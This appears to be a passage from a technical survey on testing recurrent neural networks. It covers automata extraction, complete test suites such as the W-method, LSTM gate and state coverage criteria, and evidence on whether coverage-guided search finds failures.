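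Query learning works well on small regular languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. They then trained nine networks on random ten-state automata with three symbols. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 percent of random strings at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. In a wider set of 54 experiments, 36 recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. One stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that was a poor match. These networks were small, and transformers have since largely replaced networks of this kind. However, da Silva and Yovine's sampling method also works on transformers because it needs only accept-or-reject answers.

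### Automata for scores and text

Many networks output a score or a probability instead of a yes or no. A weighted automaton has a vector *I* with the starting weight of each state, a matrix *E* for each word with the weights of the moves that the word causes, and a vector *F* with a score for each state. Its output for a text of *n* words is

I · E(w_1) · E(w_2) · … · E(w_n) · F

If the starting weights *I* and each row of every matrix are probabilities that add to 1, the model is a probabilistic automaton. An ordinary deterministic automaton is the special case in which *I* and every row have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

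Suppose a model of a toxic-comment detector has two states, "calm" with a score of 0.1 and "hostile" with a score of 0.9, and starts in "calm". The word "you" moves it from "calm" to "hostile" with probability 0.2, so the weights become 0.8 for "calm" and 0.2 for "hostile". If the next word, "idiot", moves it from "calm" to "hostile" with probability 0.9 and keeps it in "hostile" with probability 1, the weights become 0.08 and 0.92. The final score is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.84.

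*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) adapts L* to such models. Because L* becomes too slow with a natural-language vocabulary, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to grouping. It clusters the outputs that an LSTM gives after each word, then estimates transition probabilities from the recorded moves, as DeepStellar does, but separately for each word.

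Most words are too rare to give reliable transition probabilities. One dataset of news titles has 20,317 different words among 205,927 in total, and the researchers estimate that about half of them cause no more than two recorded moves between clusters. With 40 clusters, nearly every row of such a word's matrix is empty. When Wei and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, the automaton matched the LSTM's topic for only 26 percent of test titles. Filling them with equal probabilities raised this to 60 percent. They reached 84 percent by borrowing probabilities from similar clusters, giving the automaton some chance of staying in its current state, and adding altered copies of the training sentences. On toxic comments, the best agreement with the LSTM was 94 percent.

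These agreement rates are too low to establish that the automata reproduce the networks' failures. The news LSTM classified 81 percent of the test titles correctly, so an automaton could agree with it on 84 percent while matching very few of the LSTM's errors. The same is true to a lesser extent of the toxic-comment LSTM, which was right 90 percent of the time.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) applies automata learning to agents built on language models. The method abstracts the recorded interactions between an agent and its environment before learning a finite-state model, so it does not have to model every word. In a test on 12 vulnerable machines, the learned models helped to explain the behavior of an agent that looks for security flaws. The models describe strategies the agent has already used, so they do not show what it would do in situations outside the recordings.

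### What a faithful automaton would give a tester

With an automaton that matched the network exactly, a tester could list every state, find a short string that reaches each one and predict the output for any input. State and transition coverage would no longer depend on the choice of grid. But full transition coverage would still not guarantee that the tests find every error. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, distinguished operation errors, where a transition produces the wrong output, from transfer errors, where it leads to the wrong state. Tests that make every transition once detect all operation errors but can miss transfer errors, because a test may end before the wrong state affects the output.

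Chow's solution, now known as the W-method, adds inputs that identify the state a test has reached. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a modern version. It starts from a specification, an automaton that describes how the system should behave. The tester needs a set *C* of strings that reach every state of the specification and a set *W* of strings that tell its states apart. For any two different states, at least one string in *W* leads to acceptance from one state and rejection from the other. Both sets include the empty string. The test suite is

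T = C · Σ^(≤ k+1) · W

where Σ^(≤ k+1) is the set of all strings of at most *k* + 1 symbols, and the dots mean joining every string in one set to every string in the next. If the system has at most *k* more states than the specification and passes every test in *T*, it gives the right answer on every possible string. A suite with this property is complete.

For the even-number-of-a's language, *C* contains the empty string and a, and *W* needs only the empty string, since one state accepts and the other rejects. With *k* = 0, the suite is the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. L* used the same five strings for its first proposal, and the flawed network passes them all. That network behaves like an automaton with three states, one more than the language needs. With *k* = 1, the suite has 11 tests, including aaa, which the network fails.

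A tester can also use the extracted automaton as the specification and compare the network with it, which is a form of conformance testing. A failed test reveals a disagreement between the automaton and the network, so it gives L* a counterexample. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combined automata learning with conformance testing in this way in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

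### Why the guarantee does not carry over

A recurrent network satisfies some of Chow's assumptions. It starts from a fixed hidden state, and its next state depends only on the current one and the input. But Chow also assumed a limit on the number of states, which he left to human judgment, usually based on the design. A network's weights give a tester little basis for estimating that limit. If the hidden state is a list of 50 real numbers, it has infinitely many possible values. Storing each number in 32 bits reduces the total to at most 2^1,600. Many of those states may behave identically, but the tester does not know how many.

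A tester cannot set *k* very high, because the suite grows exponentially with it. For the two-state example, the suite has 3 × 2^(k+1) − 1 tests, which is 6,143 for *k* = 10 and about 6.8 × 10^15 for *k* = 50. The tester also cannot drop the limit, since *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that in general no suite is complete against every machine. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) proves that some existing methods detect errors in a much larger class of machines than their inventors had shown. A tester would still need a reason to believe that the network belongs to that class.

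The size of the alphabet also causes problems. With the 20,317 words in the news dataset and one extra state, the middle part of the formula alone contains more than 412 million two-word sequences. A speech recognizer takes lists of real numbers as input, so its alphabet is effectively infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a way to extract automata over infinite alphabets, but testing cannot try every symbol in such an alphabet. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to weighted automata, which helps with networks that output scores but gives no limit on the number of states.

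Chow also excluded systems that use counters to decide what to do next. An automaton with a fixed number of states can count only so far. It cannot, for example, recognize balanced brackets without a limit on nesting, because that requires counting how many are open. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, cite work by William Merrill suggesting that LSTMs behave like counting machines and can therefore recognize some languages that finite automata cannot. If inputs have a maximum length, some finite automaton can always reproduce the network's answers, but it may be too large to use.

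Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings of letters and brackets, with the brackets nested up to 11 deep. L* learned one more level of nesting from each new counterexample. After 400 seconds the automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When random sampling answered the equivalence queries instead, L* reached only two or three levels, because random strings are rarely balanced and almost never deeply nested. An automaton can therefore agree with its network on 99.98 percent of the training strings and still be wrong on a whole class of inputs.

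Tree automata can represent nesting to any depth, and da Silva and Yovine use them to study how networks handle malformed inputs. An earlier method, VPL*, treated every sequence with unmatched brackets as rejected without running the network on it. For a transformer trained on brackets, this produced an automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on the malformed sequences, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. The two-state automaton had left out the transformer's behavior on the inputs that the transformer was most likely to get wrong.

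### Using an imperfect automaton

Even an inaccurate automaton can help find failures, because the tester can run the network on any string where the automaton and the network might disagree. The clearest evidence comes from an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction produced strings such as "25.net", which the LSTM accepted as an email address even though it has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

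The last automaton that L* proposed for this network had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings, so it was useless as a description of the LSTM. The search found seven counterexamples, of which three were failures of the LSTM and four were errors in the automaton. The researchers could easily tell them apart because they had an exact rule for valid addresses. For a task such as topic classification, a person would usually have to judge each one.

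Another option is to learn which states tend to accompany errors. Golshanrad and Faghih clustered the hidden states of recurrent networks that classified handwritten digits and short voice commands, then trained a second model to predict errors from features of the resulting state machine, with an AUC above 0.8. The second model can warn a user that an output may be wrong, but training it requires examples of the network's errors. The search on the email network, by contrast, started with only one valid and one invalid string.

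## What do gate, cell and time-sequence criteria measure in an LSTM?

Abstract states and extracted automata treat a recurrent network's hidden state as a single point. An LSTM has separate components that store, erase and release information, so a tester can also measure what each component does at each step, without first building a model of the network. Huang, Sun and colleagues presented a tool with three such criteria in *testRNN* (2019) and reworked the criteria in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Guo, Zhao and colleagues proposed two more in *RNN-Test* (2019).

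### Inside an LSTM

At each step, an LSTM updates two vectors. The cell state c_t is its long-term memory. The hidden state h_t is the output that it passes to the next layer and to its own next step. Three gates, each a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, control the update:

f_t = σ(W_f · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f)

i_t = σ(W_i · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_o)

c_t = f_t ∗ c_(t−1) + i_t ∗ tanh(W_c · [h_(t−1), x_t] + b_c)

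h_t = o_t ∗ tanh(c_t)

Here [h_(t−1), x_t] is the previous hidden state joined to the current input, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned during training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The forget gate f_t sets how much of each entry in the old cell state the LSTM keeps. A value of 1 keeps the whole entry and a value of 0 erases it, so higher values mean less forgetting. The input gate i_t sets how much new information enters the cell state, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state.

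An LSTM can lose stored information in a single step or gradually over many steps. Suppose an LSTM that rates film reviews stores an early "not" in one entry of its cell state. Each later step multiplies what is left by the value of that entry's forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 12 percent is left after 20 steps. A single step at 0.05 leaves only 5 percent.

### Extreme values

A layer with 100 units has 100 forget-gate values at every step. Huang and colleagues replace them with their average, which they first called the forget rate and later, more accurately, the remember rate. They then rescale this average, v, using the training data:

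scaled(v) = (v − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest averages that the training inputs produced during the steps under test. A scaled value of 1 therefore means the highest average seen in training, which may be well below the value of a fully open gate.

Boundary coverage sets two conditions for each step *t*:

scaled(v_t) ≥ α_max and scaled(v_t) ≤ α_min

The tester chooses both thresholds. Coverage is the share of these conditions that at least one test meets. It is meant to make testers try inputs that push a component to its limits, as boundary tests do in ordinary software. For the input gate, the two conditions require tests in which the LSTM takes in a lot of a new item and others in which it takes in very little. For the forget gate, they require tests in which the LSTM keeps most of its memory and others in which it discards a lot.

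A tester needs the lower condition to check whether the LSTM forgets early words. But in their experiments, Huang and colleagues list only an upper threshold, 0.8, for the forget gate, and they interpret a covered step as one where the LSTM keeps its stored information. A sample run in Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, likewise has one boundary condition per step, 21 in total. With these settings, boundary coverage counts the steps at which some test made the LSTM strongly retain stored information, but does not count those at which a test made it forget.

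The average also hides what happens in individual units. If one unit out of 100 stores the "not", completely erasing it lowers the average forget gate value by at most 0.01.

Boundary coverage developed from the first tool's gate coverage, which required the unscaled forget-gate average to exceed a threshold (0.85 in the handwritten-digit example). Boundary coverage can be applied to any gate, the cell state or the hidden state, and it adds the lower condition.

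### Sudden changes

Step-wise coverage looks for large changes from one step to the next. Huang and colleagues add up the positive entries of the hidden state to get p_t and the negative entries to get n_t, then calculate

d_t = |p_t − p_(t−1)| + |n_t − n_(t−1)|

A test covers step *t* if the scaled value of d_t reaches a threshold, α_SC, set at 0.6 in the paper. Large changes in the hidden state should indicate which inputs matter most to the network. In the paper's example of a film-review classifier, "like", "horrible" and "fun" changed the hidden state more than "movie", "really" and "had". A test suite with low step-wise coverage may therefore contain few inputs with an influential word at the steps under test.

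The sum of the entries does not record which unit holds which value. If a two-unit hidden state goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), each unit changes by 0.8, but p_t is still 1.0 and n_t is still 0, so d_t is zero.

This criterion was called cell coverage in the first tool, although it measured the hidden state, not the cell state. Its threshold was an unscaled change of 6. Because d_t is a sum over units, a change of 6 could be routine in a layer with 1,000 units and is impossible in a layer with three. Scaling by the training data makes the same threshold usable on different networks.

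Boundary and step-wise coverage both count each step separately. This suits the digit classifier, which reads one row of pixels per step. With reviews, however, a test suite that already has "horrible" at step 480 gains coverage from a review with the word at step 481, even if the LSTM responds in the same way.

### Turning a curve into a string

Temporal coverage concerns the shape of a whole curve, such as a memory that builds up early and then fades. It uses symbolic aggregate approximation (SAX), which Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2003) introduced in *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms*. The tester chooses a range of steps, divides it into *w* equal segments and averages the curve within each segment. Each average gets a letter according to the interval it falls in, so the curve becomes a string of *w* letters.

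SAX places the borders between intervals so that each letter would be equally common if the values followed a normal distribution. With three letters, the borders are 0.43 standard deviations below and above the mean. Segments below the lower border get an "a", those between the borders a "b", and those above the upper border a "c". Huang and colleagues use three letters and five segments, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible strings. Temporal coverage is the share of these strings that the tests produce. In their experiments, the curve is |p_t + n_t|, the absolute value of the sum of the hidden state's components.

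Lin and colleagues rescale every curve separately, which removes differences in overall level and leaves only the shape. Huang and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so a curve that is high throughout gets different letters from one that is low throughout.

The letters may not be equally common in practice, because averaging pulls values toward the mean, as Butler and Kazakov (2012) showed in *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization*. For random data with a standard deviation of 1, averages of five points had a standard deviation of only 0.44. With the usual borders, about two-thirds of the segments would then get a "b". The effect nearly disappears for smooth curves, whose neighboring values are similar. Butler and Kazakov correct for it by rescaling again after averaging. Huang and colleagues rescale the segment averages, which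 avoids the problem as long as they also calculate the mean and standard deviation from those averages rather than from single steps.

Some strings will be more common than others even if the letters are equally common. An LSTM carries its memory forward, so neighboring segments will often get the same letter, and a string such as "acaca" may be very rare or impossible. DeepStellar's basic state coverage counts only cells that training inputs visited, but temporal coverage counts all 243 possible strings. A test suite may therefore be unable to reach 100 percent, and nobody knows in advance how many of the strings a given network can produce.

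### A worked example

Suppose an LSTM reads six-word sentences, and its average forget gate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 in training. The tester sets α_max to 0.8 and α_min to 0.2, so a test meets a boundary condition when the average is at least 0.80 or at most 0.50. The largest change between steps in training was 0.30 and the smallest was 0. With α_SC at 0.6, a test covers a step when the average changes by at least 0.18. (Gate values are never negative, so after scaling, the change in their average gives the same result as the change in their sum.)

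For temporal coverage, the tester uses three letters and three segments of two steps each. If segment averages in training had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the borders between the letters are at 0.607 and 0.693. The table shows the average forget gate for three sentences.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Step 2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
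| Step 3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Step 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Step 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Step 6 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Boundary conditions met (of 12) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-wise conditions met (of 5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| String (of 27) | cba | caa | bbb |
| First word left in memory | 7% | 7% | 8% |

In sentence 1, the average falls gradually and passes the lower boundary at step 6, but it never changes by more than 0.06 in one step. The sentence therefore satisfies a boundary condition but no step-wise condition. Sentence 2 satisfies a step-wise condition but no boundary condition, because the average drops by 0.20 at step 3 but never passes a boundary. Sentence 3 satisfies neither.

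The last row is the product of the forget gates from steps 2 to 6, assuming for simplicity that every unit has the average value. In all three sentences, the LSTM loses more than 90 percent of what it stored about the first word. A tester worried about forgotten early words is therefore about equally likely to find that failure with any of the three, even though their boundary and step-wise scores differ. No criterion in testRNN measures this product, although it is closer to what the tester wants to know.

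With only the upper boundary condition, as in the published experiments, sentence 1 would meet no boundary condition either.

The later version of testRNN can also measure how far a test is from meeting a condition. The largest scaled change in sentence 1 is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2, which is 0.4 short of the threshold. A program can alter the sentence repeatedly and keep the versions that reduce this gap. For temporal coverage, the program adds up each segment's distance from the interval of its required letter. Huang and colleagues had avoided using the criteria as targets in the first tool, because tests built to raise a coverage score may achieve little beyond raising it.

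### Why the number of strings grows so fast

Each extra position in a string can hold any of the letters, so with |Γ| letters and *w* positions there are

|Γ|^w

possible strings. With three letters, every added position triples the total. The first tool's version, sequence coverage, made strings from p_t and n_t separately, with two or three letters. If every step gets its own letter, the totals soon become impossible to cover:

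| Steps | Strings with two letters | Strings with three letters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | about 10.5 billion |
| 28 (a whole digit image) | about 268 million | about 2.3 × 10^13 |
| 500 (a whole padded review) | about 3.3 × 10^150 | about 3.6 × 10^238 |

Each input produces one string for a given curve, so a suite needs at least as many tests as there are strings to cover them all. Huang and colleagues first limited the number of strings by letting the tester select a short range of steps, such as 19 to 24. They later added averaging over segments, which keeps the total at 243 strings for any input length.

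Averaging makes temporal coverage less sensitive to single words. For film reviews, Huang and colleagues test steps 400 to 500, so each of the five segments contains about 20 words. If one word changes the curve by 0.3 for a single step, the segment's average changes by only 0.015, which will rarely change the letter. Detecting the effect of single words requires more segments, but going from five to ten raises the number of possible strings from 243 to 59,049.

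### Coverage of hidden and cell states in RNN-Test

Guo, Zhao and colleagues wanted criteria that do not depend on training data. Their hidden-state coverage counts a hidden unit as covered when it has the largest value in its vector:

HS_C = (hidden units that are the largest in their vector) / (all hidden units)

The later layers turn the hidden state into scores for the possible outputs, such as the next word. Guo, Zhao and colleagues reason that the hidden unit with the largest value probably determines the prediction, so a thorough test suite should make every unit the largest at least once. This is *DeepGauge*'s top-k neuron coverage with *k* = 1, applied separately at each step and layer.

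The reasoning is weak for units with large negative values. In the vector (0.1, −0.9, 0.3, 0.2), the third unit has the largest value, but the second may affect the output more. The weights of the next layer also matter, since a unit with a large value and a small weight contributes little.

The formula from Guo, Zhao and colleagues counts every hidden unit separately for each input in a batch. Each vector normally has exactly one largest unit, so with *E* units per vector, every batch scores 1/*E*, whatever the inputs are. The score can rise as testing continues only if the tester combines inputs, counting a unit as covered at a step once any test has made it the largest there. *N* tests can then cover at most *N* of the *E* units at each step, so the score depends heavily on suite size. With 1,000 units, for example, 100 tests cannot score above 10 percent.

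Cell-state coverage divides the range of tanh(c_t), from −1 to 1, into five sections. For each section, it gives the share of cell-state entries that fall there:

CS_C(section) = (entries with tanh(c) in the section) / (all entries)

If the sections have equal width, their borders are at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The cell state itself has no fixed limits, so the two outer sections contain all entries above about 0.69 or below about −0.69. Guo, Zhao and colleagues found that most entries fall in the middle and few near the ends. They suppose that tests reaching the outer sections explore more of the ways the LSTM keeps context. An entry near zero is harder to interpret, since the LSTM may have erased it or never stored anything there.

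This criterion resembles KMNC but uses the same fixed range for every unit, so a unit whose values always stay between −0.2 and 0.2 covers only one of the five sections. Cell-state coverage requires a network with a cell state, but hidden-state coverage also works on simpler recurrent networks, including gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but no separate cell state.

### Choosing the settings

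Hidden-state coverage is the only one of the ten criteria for recurrent networks in the survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues that has no settings to choose. Cell-state coverage requires the tester to choose the number of sections. For testRNN, the tester must choose which component to measure, which steps to include, the thresholds α_max, α_min and α_SC, and the numbers of segments and letters.

Berthier and colleagues set the boundary threshold at 0.7, and Huang and colleagues set it at 0.8. Higher thresholds and more letters make the criteria harder to satisfy, so a suite needs more tests to reach the same score. Huang and colleagues treat their fixed settings as a limitation of their experiments. They do not base the thresholds on when an LSTM starts to make mistakes, so a score of 80 percent has no fixed meaning.

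Huang and colleagues argue that, under ideal settings, temporal coverage is the strongest of their three criteria, meaning that no suite can score higher on it than on boundary or step-wise coverage. They also rank DeepStellar's state coverage below boundary coverage and its transition coverage below step-wise coverage. They note that these rankings may not hold in practice, where settings may not be ideal.

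The settings in the worked example allow a counterexample. Suppose there are 27 sentences, one for each possible string, and the average forget gate is 0.60 throughout every "a" segment, 0.65 in every "b" and 0.70 in every "c". Temporal coverage is 100 percent because every string appears. Boundary and step-wise coverage are both zero because the average never falls to 0.50 or rises to 0.80, and never changes by more than 0.10 between steps.

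## Do recurrent coverage criteria help to find failures?

A criterion with arbitrary settings could still be useful if raising its score led testers to failures. Experiments on recurrent networks bear on three different claims, which the papers tend to merge:

- Coverage rises when a tester adds adversarial examples to a suite.
- A search guided by coverage finds more adversarial examples than other searches.
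- Suites with more coverage find more of the errors that a network makes on ordinary inputs.

Testers care most about errors on ordinary inputs, but evidence from adversarial examples does not settle whether recurrent coverage criteria help to find them. The table gives the set-ups of the four main experiments on test generation.

| System | Networks | Starting inputs | Compared with | What counted as a failure |
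|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCruiser | Speech recognizer (DeepSpeech 0.3.0) | 100 recordings | No other search | Too many wrong words after changes such as noise or speed |
| DeepStellar | Two small digit classifiers | 100 images | Random testing, search on the unrolled network | Wrong digit after changes such as rotation or noise |
| testRNN | Four LSTMs, for digits, film reviews, molecules and videos | 200 per network | Random changes, same number of tests | Different output after a small change |
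| RNN-Test | Language model, spelling corrector, speech recognizer (DeepSpeech 0.1.1) | 25 sentences, 160 sentences, 20 recordings | Random changes, gradient-based attacks | Worse performance after a small change |

In all four, the failures come from inputs that the tool altered. DeepCruiser's inputs are the closest to ordinary use, since people often speak quickly or in noisy rooms. Transformers have since largely replaced this generation of networks.

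### Adding adversarial examples to a suite

The DeepStellar experiments give good evidence that adversarial examples can raise coverage. They started with 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed perfectly, then added either 10,000 slightly altered copies or 1,100 adversarial recordings. Each adversarial recording sounded like the original to a listener but was designed to make DeepSpeech transcribe one of 11 commands.

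| Grid | Coverage | Originals | With 10,000 altered copies | With 1,100 adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | States | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| | Transitions | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | States | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| | Transitions | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6 directions, 20 intervals | States | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| | Transitions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

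The adversarial recordings scored higher than the altered copies even though there were only about a ninth as many of them, so suite size cannot explain the difference. But the altered copies repeat the same 100 sentences, while the adversarial recordings push the network toward 11 new phrases. Ordinary recordings of other sentences might have raised coverage just as much, but the experiment did not include any.

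Huang and colleagues dealt with suite size differently. They added harmless altered inputs until coverage had almost stopped rising, then switched to adversarial ones, and coverage rose again. This second rise was clearest for temporal coverage on film reviews. The tool may also have altered one group of inputs more strongly than the other, which could account for some of the increase.

Another experiment used a digit classifier trained with a backdoor, which makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a small pattern. Adding clean test images to the training images did not change any of the three coverage scores. Adding images with the pattern raised step-wise coverage by 3 to 7 percentage points and temporal coverage by 2 or 3 points, but did not affect boundary coverage. On a network without the backdoor, images with the pattern raised coverage no more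 than clean ones did.

These results show that failing inputs often cover something new, but a tester needs evidence that inputs covering something new often fail. Suppose the model fails on 100 of 10,000 altered inputs. If 90 of those 100 cover a new state, but so do half of the other 9,900, then the model fails on fewer than 2 percent of the inputs that cover a new state.

### Guided search against random search

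Du and colleagues ran DeepCruiser's guided search for 12 hours on each of four grids. State coverage rose from 26.1 to 43.2 percent on the coarsest grid and from 5.5 to 28.4 percent on the finest. The generated recordings also had higher average word error rates when the grid was finer. They ran no random search for comparison, so we cannot tell how many of these errors would have appeared after 12 hours of unguided changes.

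In DeepStellar's evaluation, the guided search found three times as many adversarial examples as random testing and hundreds of times as many as the search on the unrolled network. Some of that advantage may come from the queue, which keeps altered images so that repeated changes build up. Isolating the effect of coverage would require a random search that also keeps altered images but chooses them by chance.

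Huang and colleagues compared random changes with a search aimed at uncovered conditions, using the same number of tests for both. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Network | Tests | Adversarial examples: random | Guided | Starting inputs that led to one: random | Guided | Boundary coverage: random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 | 57% | 100% |
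| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 | 84% | 100% |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 | 95% | 100% |
| Videos | 10,000 | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 | 82% | 100% |

Coverage guidance produced more adversarial examples on every network, but the increase was only 3 to 19 percent. The examples also came from more starting inputs, most noticeably for digits.

The comparison gives the guided search more computing time per test. In each round, the program makes several altered copies of its best candidates and runs the network on all of them, but adds only the final result to the suite. Random search might have done as well if it had run the network equally often. On digits and videos, the guided search's adversarial examples were also on average 27 and 21 percent farther from the originals than those from random search, and larger changes are more likely to cause errors. The best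 evidence for guidance comes from film reviews, where the guided search found 19 percent more adversarial examples with smaller changes.

The molecule network's failures are the closest to natural errors. The network predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in fat from a line of text describing the molecule's structure. Each test replaces one valid description of a molecule with another, so a chemist could easily enter any of the failing inputs. Guidance increased the number of failures by less than 3 percent, but random changes had already brought coverage above 90 percent on all three criteria.

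Guo, Zhao and colleagues quote an earlier set of testRNN results in which guided search looked much better. It found 63 adversarial digits in 2,000 tests, while random search found 26. But its average change to the image was almost four times as large.

Huang and colleagues also generated 100,000 tests from 100 digit images with each search method. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial examples when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. testRNN found 1,778 with random changes and 1,830 with guidance. Guidance raised testRNN's three coverage scores from between 57 and 70 percent to 100 percent, but added only 52 adversarial examples. If the tests were independent, a difference of around 60 could easily arise by chance.

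Random search therefore did better than both DeepStellar searches here, whereas guided search had a threefold advantage in DeepStellar's own evaluation. The two results are hard to reconcile because the tools may alter images in different ways. testRNN adds random noise to the pixels, while DeepStellar's changes include rotation, scaling and brightness.

Huang and colleagues also compared how varied the failures were. For two starting images, they measured how widely the adversarial examples were spread around the original, on a scale where −1 means that all the changes point in the same direction. testRNN scored about −0.28, DeepStellar about −0.45 and a gradient-based attack about −0.58. But random noise already points in many directions, and they gave no separate score for testRNN's random search, so coverage may have contributed little to the variety.

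### Coverage as a target for gradient-based search

A gradient-based search calculates which small change to an input would most increase a chosen quantity. RNN-Test combines two quantities: how far the LSTM's states depart from their usual relationship with each other, and the value of hidden-state or cell-state entries that are close to being covered. Guo, Zhao and colleagues also tried the coverage quantity alone and combined with FGSM, a standard gradient-based attack. All the methods started from the same inputs and ran three times.

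They trained the language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. For the other two networks, the table gives the share of altered inputs that reduced performance.

| Search | Language model: perplexity | Spelling corrector: success | Speech recognizer: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 230 | 64.6% | 40.7% |
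| Neuron coverage only | 150 | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Hidden-state coverage only | 238 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Cell-state coverage only | 237 | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| FGSM only | 240 | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| FGSM and hidden-state coverage | 257 | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| FGSM and cell-state coverage | 257 | 70.8% | 90.0% |
| RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage | 285 | 73.6% | 100% |
| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 277 | 76.4% | 100% |

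Neuron coverage produced no adversarial inputs for the language model, so perplexity stayed at its original 150. Hidden-state coverage produced them for 94.7 percent of the inputs and cell-state coverage for 97.2 percent. The advantage of state coverage here depends on how Guo, Zhao and colleagues defined a neuron. They treated the whole hidden state of each layer at each step as one neuron, so a network with two layers and ten steps had only 20 neurons. At most four inputs covered all of them, which left the search no uncovered neurons to target. Huang and colleagues counted every entry of the hidden state separately, which would have given the search many more targets.

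The percentages for the language model are also weak evidence about failures. They measure how often the search managed to replace a word at all, which random replacement always does. Compared with random replacement, state coverage alone raised perplexity by only about 3 percent. Higher perplexity is not necessarily a failure, either. In one example, RNN-Test changed "no it was n't black Monday" to end in "black $", and perplexity roughly doubled, but a good language model should assign the changed sentence a lower probability.

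Comparing FGSM with and without coverage is the clearest test of what coverage adds. Adding state coverage raised the language model's perplexity by 7 percent but did not increase the success rate on either of the other networks. The full RNN-Test method did better on speech, but the difference between 90 and 100 percent is only two of 20 recordings. The success rates also do not include RNN-Test's attack without coverage, so the improvement may come from the attack itself.

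Guo, Zhao and colleagues retrained the language model with adversarial inputs added to its training data. Perplexity fell from 117.5 to 102.8 on the test text but only from 122.4 to 121.0 on separate validation text. They made the adversarial inputs by changing single words in test sentences, so the retrained model may have already seen much of the test text.

### Coverage and errors on ordinary inputs

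None of these comparisons shows that a suite with higher coverage finds more errors on ordinary inputs. There is better evidence that coverage reflects the variety of a suite. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from 100 starting inputs, taken either from one class or from all the classes they used. With all the classes instead of one, boundary coverage rose from 10 to 95 percent for digits and from 23 to 81 percent for film reviews. Temporal coverage rose from 38 to 79 percent for digits and from 24 to 64 percent for reviews. The suites were the same size, so these increases reflect the content of the tests. However, a tester can measure this kind of variety by counting the classes in a suite, without looking inside the network.

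Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, compared coverage criteria on an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One test suite held 17,500 real reviews. A second held 17,500 reviews made by shuffling the words of only 100 real ones, and a third held ten times as many shuffled reviews. They expected the real reviews to score highest, followed by the larger shuffled suite. Their own criterion, NLC, matched this order, giving the real reviews 1,280, the larger shuffled suite 133 and the smaller one 11. Of 26 other combinations of criterion and setting, only one ranked all three suites as expected.

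Under the older criteria, the more varied real reviews scored higher than an equally large suite of shuffled reviews in 17 of the 26 combinations. Nearly all of these 17 still missed the expected order because the suite with ten times as many shuffled reviews scored even higher, which is the suite-size confound again. NLC largely avoids this confound because adding more inputs of the same kind does not by itself make activations vary more.

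The expected order of the test suites is uncertain, and Kim and colleagues question it. Shuffled reviews contain word sequences unlike any in the training data, so they may produce states that real reviews do not. Also, the comparison ranks the suites by variety and does not count failures.

The speech experiments link internal states to errors, but only for individual recordings. Du and colleagues found that altered recordings with more transcription errors tended to share fewer abstract states with their originals. In the DeepStellar experiments, the correlation between this overlap and the number of changed words ranged from −0.06 to −0.62, depending on the network and the grid. Stronger noise could explain both the lower overlap and the errors, since it changes the hidden states and makes words harder to recognize. An altered recording can also share few states with its original without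 covering any state that is new to the test suite.

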